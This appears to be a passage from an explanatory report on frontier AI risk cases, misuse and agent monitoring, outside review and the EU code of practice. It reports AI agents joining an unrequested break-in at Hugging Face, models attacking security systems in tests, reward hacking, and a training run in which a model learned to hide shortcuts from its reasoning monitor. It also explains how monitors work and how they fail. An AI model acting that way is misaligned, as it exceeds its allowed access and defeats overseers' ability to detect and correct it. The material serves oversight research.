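Anthropic also gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, staff messages and code, and asked it whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, acknowledged the conflict of interest. It called the misalignment section largely faithful but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment.

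The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without addressing them in more detail. The same review revealed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating. A model's approval of a safety case about itself is weak evidence that the model is safe, because a misaligned model would approve it too. Its criticisms are more useful, since people at Anthropic could check them against the same records.

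### The gap in the biological filters

The August report also disclosed a gap in one of Anthropic's main safeguards, its ASL-3 filters against help with biological weapons. From their introduction in May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models.

About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges over the eleven months. Outside vendors had vetted these users, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even attackers with basic skills. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so the usual reviews could not have revealed the problem.

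Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

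Finding nothing concerning in 30 randomly chosen transcripts is fairly reassuring but not conclusive, because up to about 10 percent of the full group of 378 could still be concerning. The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

The gap weakens the earlier safety claim more. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low". It now says that the February report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and has revised that rating to "low". The filters may have worked as well as Anthropic's tests indicated, but Anthropic was wrong about where they ran, and no test of the filters themselves would have found that mistake.

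A small gap in coverage can matter a lot when a safeguard has to be strong. Suppose a developer needs to block 94 percent of attackers from getting its model's help, and its filters block 94 percent of the attackers they cover. If 5 percent of attackers use a channel with no filters, the developer blocks only 89 percent overall, and the share who get help rises from 6 to almost 11 percent.

Anthropic concluded that the discovery makes similar problems more likely. It had already found one in April, when it confirmed after an outside tip that a few contractors had used models without authorisation. These included Mythos Preview, which they used for about two weeks without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning of the unauthorised use, and they obtained no model weights or customer data.

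The company had also changed its biological-risk threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but says that they don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but readers comparing the February and August reports need to account for the change in the threshold as well as the changes in the models.

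### METR's review of the section on automated research

In its November review of the August report's section on automated research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold.

Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

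Anthropic's policy set the threshold at two. The public wording would lead a reader to conclude that the threshold was still some way off, while the private wording showed that the company might already have reached it. Anthropic's phrase accurately summarized its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered more to anyone deciding how worried to be.

In informal polls in October, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR again gave staff opinion little weight, and estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures can be right, because a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for a training run to finish.

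### Redactions

Outsiders can check a safety case only as far as the developer lets them see the evidence. For the pilot, Anthropic asked METR to comment on its redactions. METR assessed how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were small and mostly covered technical details of training, and METR considered them reasonable. Anthropic followed METR's recommendation to disclose in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute behind Opus 4, but it kept the estimate redacted.

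The redactions in November were far larger and covered most of the evidence on acceleration that METR had found most informative. Brinsa reports that METR warned readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic says the evidence it withheld could help other developers move faster. That reason is credible, and such help could make the race between developers more dangerous. But a developer could give the same reason for withholding almost any good evidence about acceleration, and the public cannot tell whether a particular redaction was necessary. METR has the right to disclose that a redaction exists and whether a conclusion depends on it, which at least prevents the company from making a review look more complete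 than it is.

### Assessors inside the companies

The terms of access have varied widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review of the August case as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed publication but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer who knows the company can block publication may still write more cautiously.

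METR had much more information for its study of acceleration, including test scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

In October, Anthropic replaced case-by-case arrangements with a standing one, announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees received access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

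Anthropic compares its assessors to the supervisors whom some banking regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a newsletter article written a month before the terms came out, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and personal ties to the industry that would disqualify an accountant from auditing the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

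The criticism about authority is right. METR reviews Anthropic's work with the company's permission, without the legal powers of a bank supervisor, and it can't stop a release. The criticism about independence fits METR's record less well. METR publicly called the evidence in one report inadequate, and in reviewing another it thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold the company had not yet acknowledged crossing. Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was gathering transcripts for METR, so even an assessor without authority can lead a company to find its own mistakes.

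Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the company published it. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose about itself.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

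METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the attack. No user had asked for the attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". The harm occurred before any release, so a safety case written for release would have come too late to prevent it.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 call for a safety case earlier, before a reinforcement-learning run begins. They also provide for a dissenting report, vetoes for senior reviewers, and automatic pauses. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, so the guidelines are better evidence of the company's aims than of what it can already demonstrate.

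The dissenting report resembles the opposing "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed, and it gives the people who approve a run a view other than the project team's. A veto lets an unconvinced reviewer stop the run instead of just recording an objection. An automatic pause is useful because a team in the middle of an expensive run will find reasons to continue, and the pause doesn't depend on anyone deciding to interrupt the run.

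But a pause works only if something triggers it, so the developer has to specify beforehand what behaviour would count as a warning and look for it throughout the training run. The warning may also be a behaviour nobody expected. A safety argument made before training has less evidence than one made at release, because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer has to rely on earlier models, on its choice of training tasks, and on the security of the computers where the model will run. Safety engineers such as Feakins and colleagues have asked AI developers for this kind of early reasoning.

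### Cases from Google DeepMind and a review of four companies

In its safety case, which Barrett and colleagues reviewed, Google DeepMind argues only that a model lacks the abilities it would need to scheme against its developer. Anthropic's August report covers more, since the company also has to consider models that might behave badly and explain how it would respond. Anthropic is also more candid about failures. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about gaps in its own safeguards.

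An outside organisation can instead write the assessment itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examines the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents inside a company operate without its knowledge or control. METR reports that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

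METR assessed four companies in one exercise, which makes them easier to compare than if each had chosen its own definitions and evidence. A joint assessment also depends less on any one company's willingness to publish its mistakes. But it is slow to organise and covers a fixed period. This one covered the month ending on March 16, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

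## Monitoring models in use

A published assessment covers a fixed period, but people use a model every day and its developer keeps changing it. Developers therefore monitor their models by recording how people use them and how the models behave, then searching the records for signs of harm.

Monitoring can reveal problems that tests miss. Testers may send a model thousands of requests, while the public sends millions, in more languages and for more purposes than the testers tried. A failure too rare to appear in a test can therefore occur many times a day in public use. Developers also give models new tools after release, and people find new ways to misuse the models.

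Internal use can reveal failures before a release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. Before restoring limited access, it also began monitoring whole task runs and gave users more control.

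### How developers detect misuse

A developer's defences against misuse work at different speeds. The model's own refusals come first. Classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers, can block a harmful exchange while it is happening. Slower systems then search stored records for patterns across many conversations and accounts. OpenAI uses all three layers. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. For Astra, it made its safeguards better at taking a user's other conversations into account.

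Coordinated misuse is often hard to detect from a single conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a large group of requests to Anthropic's Claude for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic but from many different accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, found that they were part of a coordinated scheme, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for one violation of that kind, but it removed these because they were coordinated.

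Anthropic lets only a few designated staff read flagged conversations, in a secure environment. If they confirm misuse, the company can ban the accounts. A banned user may come back or move to another company's model, so investigators have a reason to map the whole network before closing any accounts. They can also pass what they learn to the people who maintain the safeguards. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to deal with newly discovered ways to bypass its safeguards, and is working with other companies on a common scale for rating how serious these bypasses are.

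Confirmed cases also improve the developer's risk model. The estimate for the invented four-step attack was based on 20 attempts a year. Suppose monitoring confirms 12 attempts in six months, and tests suggest that the system catches about half of all attempts. The true figure is then closer to 48 a year. If the model quadruples attackers' chance of success, safeguards must now remove 93 percent of the added risk instead of 83 percent. The developer has to strengthen its safeguards or lower its capability threshold, even though the model hasn't changed.

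### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier is usually wrong when it flags a conversation. Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with a model, and 100 of these are serious attempts at misuse. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones a day, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

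In general, if *q* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful ones that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = *qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

When *q* is tiny, reducing *f* helps far more than raising *s*. Catching every harmful conversation would add only five correct alarms a day, while lowering *f* from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would remove 90,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, *f* would have to be about one in 100,000.

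No single classifier is likely to be that precise, so developers check the flagged conversations again with slower methods. In the next table, a larger model rereads everything the classifier flagged and keeps 90 percent of the harmful conversations and 1 percent of the harmless ones. A third check looks at the rest of each account's activity and keeps 80 percent of the remaining harmful conversations and 5 percent of the remaining harmless ones.

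| Stage | Harmful conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations in a day | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| After the larger model | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |
| After the account check | 68 | 50 | 58% |

The extra checks reduce the number of cases human reviewers see from 100,000 a day to about 118, most of which are harmful conversations. But the checks also discard 27 harmful conversations that the classifier had caught. A developer worried about mass-casualty weapons might accept many more false alarms to avoid losing those conversations.

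The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that the checks make mistakes independently. All three may wrongly flag a security engineer who is testing a company's own servers. If the larger model kept 20 percent of the harmless conversations because it made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, reviewers would have more than 1,000 cases a day, and about 94 percent of them would be harmless.

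The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer does next. Sending a harmless conversation to a second model uses a little computing power, whereas blocking it annoys the user, and a wrongful ban could cut someone off from their work. It makes sense to require stronger evidence for harsher measures.

Misses, unlike false alarms, don't come to the developer's attention. In the example, the classifier misses five harmful conversations a day among the 9.9 million it doesn't flag. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 0.5 percent chance of finding one. The developer can instead estimate the miss rate by writing its own harmful requests and counting how many the classifier catches, but real attackers' requests may be harder to detect.

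### Finding risks that nobody listed

A classifier can detect only the kinds of misuse that someone has thought to define. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to show staff what people are doing with Claude without their having to know what to look for. It works in five steps:

1. A model extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic, while a simple program counts things like the number of turns.
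2. Clio converts each topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into groups of near neighbours.
3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. Clio arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Staff explore the result on a map, which they can colour by features such as the language of the conversation or how often Claude refused.

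Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated in several languages, with a known mix of topics. Clio put them in the right broad category 94 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier than artificial ones, and a broad category such as "writing" doesn't reveal much about misuse, so the result is better evidence for the accuracy of Clio's overall picture than for that of any small group within it. Clio is cheap to run, at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

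In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Staff had tested that ability beforehand but didn't expect to have thought of every risk, so they ran Clio after the release. They used what they found to refine the safeguards and act against some accounts. They also ran Clio before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules forbid, such as writing campaign material.

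Clio can also help find misuse that classifiers miss. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31 percent of conversations in a group that Clio had labelled as unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. This check treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't find misuse that both the ratings and the classifiers miss.

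Clio's main weakness is that it detects only patterns shared by many conversations. A single request for help with a pathogen would not form a group, however dangerous the request. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't establish what a user intended or what happened after the conversation, and can't prove that a particular kind of misuse is absent. Anthropic therefore uses Clio to generate leads and doesn't automatically ban anyone based on its groups.

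The same data can support studies of ordinary use. In a random sample of a million conversations, more than 10 percent were about web and mobile app development. Findings like this help risk assessors see which legitimate users a stricter safeguard would affect and which uses are growing fast enough to need their own threat model.

Users can also reveal failures, often without meaning to. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a reasoning model studies how people respond to an answer to detect whether the model that gave it did something wrong, and what. Formal complaints are clearer evidence, but few people make them. Neither source helps much against deliberate misuse, because a user who gets dangerous help has no reason to complain.

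Outsiders with no stake in the misuse can help more. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that some contractors were using its models without authorisation. A bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws privately, encourages such tips. It mainly attracts people who enjoy looking for flaws, so it shows how a safeguard can fail but not how often criminals exploit the failure.

### What a threat-intelligence report can show

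AI companies publish some of their investigations as threat-intelligence reports. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert influence campaigns, one apparently from Russia and one from Iran, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian campaign 4 on a six-point severity scale, and had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

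The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). OpenAI usually did not see them use its models to create material for the campaign, so a filter for propaganda alone might have missed them. The reports helped investigators because they gave them information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia (Huo, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

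The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles to news sites under their names. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. The operators also used ChatGPT to polish articles, draft pitches and write batches of social media comments.

OpenAI could see what the operators typed into ChatGPT, but had much less evidence of what they achieved. The Russian operators told their superior that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they had a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI independently confirmed part of this, because some of the stories had spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The Iranian operators' comments attracted few likes or replies. One site that carried their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook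 followers, but that doesn't show how many people read the articles. Even a count of readers wouldn't show how many changed their minds, and DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, considers it an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion at all.

OpenAI also could not firmly identify who was behind either campaign. It found signs of a link between the Russian accounts and an organisation that others have described as a successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, but did not name a specific group as responsible. Local staff, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, produced much of the Russian centre's published research without AI.

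The report is also weak evidence of marginal risk. OpenAI wrote that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier, so the operators might have achieved nearly as much without ChatGPT. The report covers only campaigns that OpenAI detected, so a rise in the number of such reports could result from more misuse or better detection. The earliest Iranian article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, about fifteen months before the company published its findings.

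### Watching what the model does

A developer also has to watch for harm that no user intended. This matters most for agents, which use tools to act on other computers. A useful record of an agent's work includes the user's instructions, the model's written reasoning, and every command it ran or file it changed. A monitor can then compare what the agent did with what the user asked for.

OpenAI had a system of this kind for its internal coding agents by March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session after it ended and sent suspicious cases to people. According to AiNews, the system raised its alarms within 30 minutes, which is soon enough to discover that an agent deleted the wrong files but not to prevent it.

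After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI added more and faster layers of monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, in order: activation probes (small detectors that read a model's internal signals), a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond to what the system finds. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and monitors every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

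Probes are attractive as a first layer of monitoring because they need so little compute that they can run constantly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by gaming the grading instead of doing the task. The company built probes that detect this signal in real time. A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, but its accuracy is limited by the quality of the examples used to build it.

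#### Automatic stops

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different precautions for research, internal use and public release. During research, the company trains models without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

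An agent that takes one action every five seconds would take seven more actions in that time. The delay before the order to stop usually matters more. If a monitor took 30 minutes to detect a problem, the same agent would take 360 actions before anyone gave the order. A system that stops an agent automatically avoids much of this delay, but its mistakes also take effect immediately.

OpenAI applies similar monitoring to the public's use of Astra whenever the model uses tools. Classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions, and stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before Astra continues. For customers who connect to Astra from their own software, the task stops.

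OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. The base-rate problem helps explain why. If the monitor stops only one harmless action in 10,000, a task with ten actions has a 0.1 percent chance of being interrupted, but a task with 1,000 actions has almost a 10 percent chance.

Monitoring on this scale is also expensive. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing cost during development at 20 percent. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to cut this cost after a few months without an incident.

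#### Escalation to people

Automated monitors can stop an agent, but people still have to work out what happened and decide what to change. There is often too much evidence for them to read. For its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse this material and still had doubts about whether the AI's account of the agents was accurate. Investigators can reduce the risk of relying on a wrong account by reading a random sample of the transcripts and checking the AI's conclusions against it.

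In September, OpenAI adopted a process for disclosing what its investigations find. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The reports let other developers test for the same behaviour, though OpenAI decides which cases to publish.

#### Interpreting fewer alarms

OpenAI also uses records of real work to test a model before its release. AI Productivity's *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production* describes how this works for chat. The company takes real conversations without identifying details, removes the original answer and has an unreleased model write a new one, which automated monitors then check. In a similar replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

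The number of flagged tasks depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. OpenAI found Astra harder than Sol to monitor through written reasoning, so part of the fall in flags could come from weaker detection. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor detected 90 percent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60 percent of Astra's. Sol's 73 flagged tasks would then imply about 81 actual cases and Astra's 34 about 57, a fall of 30 percent instead of 53. A developer needs real estimates of these detection rates before it can treat fewer flags as proof of better behaviour.

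Other tests support OpenAI's view that Astra's behaviour improved. In one, based on the Hugging Face break-in, the company gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. This result is based on what the models did rather than what they wrote, but Astra may have recognised some of the tests.

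### When training hides misbehaviour

A developer that catches a model misbehaving will want to train it to stop. But if the developer penalises the model in training whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the model may learn to misbehave without setting off the monitor.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the run only by what the model wrote would have seen a large improvement.

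OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported the same problem a year and a half earlier. Penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the model hide its intent. Two companies have seen the effect in different models, so it is unlikely to be specific to one training run.

Google cites its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can instead act on what a monitor finds by removing the loophole that made the shortcut possible, correcting the grading that rewarded it, or building a new test for the behaviour. It can also keep one monitor entirely separate from training, so that the model is never trained to satisfy it. Developers will still be tempted to penalise the reasoning, because doing so is easy and immediately makes the monitor's figures look better.

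### What developers cannot see

People tell AI models about their illnesses, their finances and their employers' plans, so monitoring can itself do harm. Clio has four protections against this. The model that summarises each conversation leaves out private details, and so does the model that describes each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any remaining group that contains private information. In a check of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final groups.

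Tamkin and colleagues concede that this result comes from testing rather than a mathematical guarantee, which is hard to give for free-form text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information could leak from summaries like Clio's.

The protections also limit what Clio can find, since a discarded group may be important. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it therefore drops the minimum group size and the final check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Tracing is hard to avoid, because a company has to identify an account to ban it. But users' privacy then depends on Anthropic's internal rules and on staff following them.

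Monitoring does not cover all users. Anthropic's safety investigations exclude certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose agreements forbid it to keep their data. When a business builds its own product on a model, the developer may see the requests but not know which of the business's customers sent them or what they did with the answers. Banning the business to stop one customer might cut off thousands of innocent ones. The business could do some of the monitoring itself, but it may lack the expertise, and the developer won't see patterns across several businesses.

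A developer can also be wrong about what its monitoring covers, as Anthropic was when its biological filters and their logs were missing from some of its platforms for eleven months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors "most" internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools. The unmonitored uses may be few, but a developer can't assume that they resemble the monitored ones, because people who want to avoid attention have a reason to seek out whatever isn't monitored.

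A developer that publishes a model's weights loses almost all of its ability to monitor how the model is used and to intervene. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware, and the developer receives no logs. It can't ban a user or stop an agent, and people who already have the weights don't need to install its improvements. It can still collect reports of misuse, follow the modified versions that people share, and test those versions for dangerous abilities. Cloud companies that run the model for customers can monitor their own services, but none of these measures reveal what a person does with a private copy.

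Open-weight models also make it harder to judge the benefit of monitoring closed models. If a company bans someone who can switch to an open model of similar ability, the ban protects the company's own service but may reduce total risk very little. A ban reduces risk more when the closed model is much more capable than any open one.

A safety case for an open model therefore can't rely on catching misuse after release, so the developer needs a wider margin in its tests beforehand. The developer could first offer the model as an online service for several months and study how people use it. That would reveal common kinds of misuse and some failures that the tests had missed, but an attacker could wait until the model was available to download.

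## What laws require and how company frameworks score

Companies began voluntarily setting thresholds, testing models and monitoring them. The European Union and three US states have since passed laws that make parts of this compulsory for the largest developers. These laws mostly require developers to write down how they manage risk and to report what goes wrong. They let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

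### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Systemic risks are large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). They also apply to companies outside the EU that offer such models there.

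Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. According to CSET, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, while developers that don't sign have to prove their compliance another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code with a statement from the chairs who led the drafting. They wrote that part for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that the Act's compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

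A signatory first writes a framework with risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Every signatory needs tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's own policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so that policy alone would not satisfy this rule.

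The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether risk is acceptable. It has to add a safety margin for abilities its tests missed, later improvements, and safeguards that attackers get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer can't proceed until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to withdraw the model. But the code sets no maximum risk and lets a developer express its estimate as a word such as "moderate", so two signatories could accept very different risks and both comply.

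The developer must also forecast in its framework when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must state its assumptions. Suppose it estimates a 30 percent chance of crossing the next tier within six months, and the safeguards for that tier take nine months to build. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could then ask whether work on them has begun. The office receives the full framework, but the developer has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders may never learn how accurate the forecasts were.

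#### Evidence and justification

Signatories run light, often automated tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute. Before release, they do a full assessment with "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They report the results with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random sampling stops a developer from showing only its best examples, but if a model behaved suspiciously in 10 percent of runs, five samples would miss it 59 percent of the time.

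All of this goes into a Model Report, which resembles a safety case. The developer has to explain in detail why the risk is acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed. It has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the justification, it has to finish updating the report before releasing the change.

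The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. This gives it an advantage over readers of public risk reports, who often can't see the most informative evidence. But developers don't need the office's approval to release a model. They must submit the report by the day the model goes on the market, and a developer acting in good faith can submit a shorter interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. People could then use the model for three weeks before the office sees the full argument that it is safe.

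The deadline for the Model Report also depends on the model going on the market, so no report is due while a company keeps a powerful model for its own staff. The company still has to run the lighter tests, and worrying results can lead to a full assessment.

#### Monitoring and outside assessment

After release, signatories must collect information about what the model can do and how people use it. The code suggests methods such as bug bounties, user feedback and logs that protect privacy, but signatories choose which to use. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This access isn't required if the model is similar to one already accepted as safe. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business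 days, and they can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

Before release, the developer includes any available reports from outside evaluators in its Model Report. If it used none, it must show that it qualified for an exemption. The code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer chooses the evaluator but must explain its choice.

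#### Serious incidents

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

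Developers must report an incident even if they only reasonably suspect that the model was involved. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The deadlines start when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so they can't make up for poor monitoring. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in January. If that counted as a serious breach, Anthropic would have met the code's deadline by reporting it within five days of the discovery, even though the breach had happened seven months earlier.

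#### Enforcement

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

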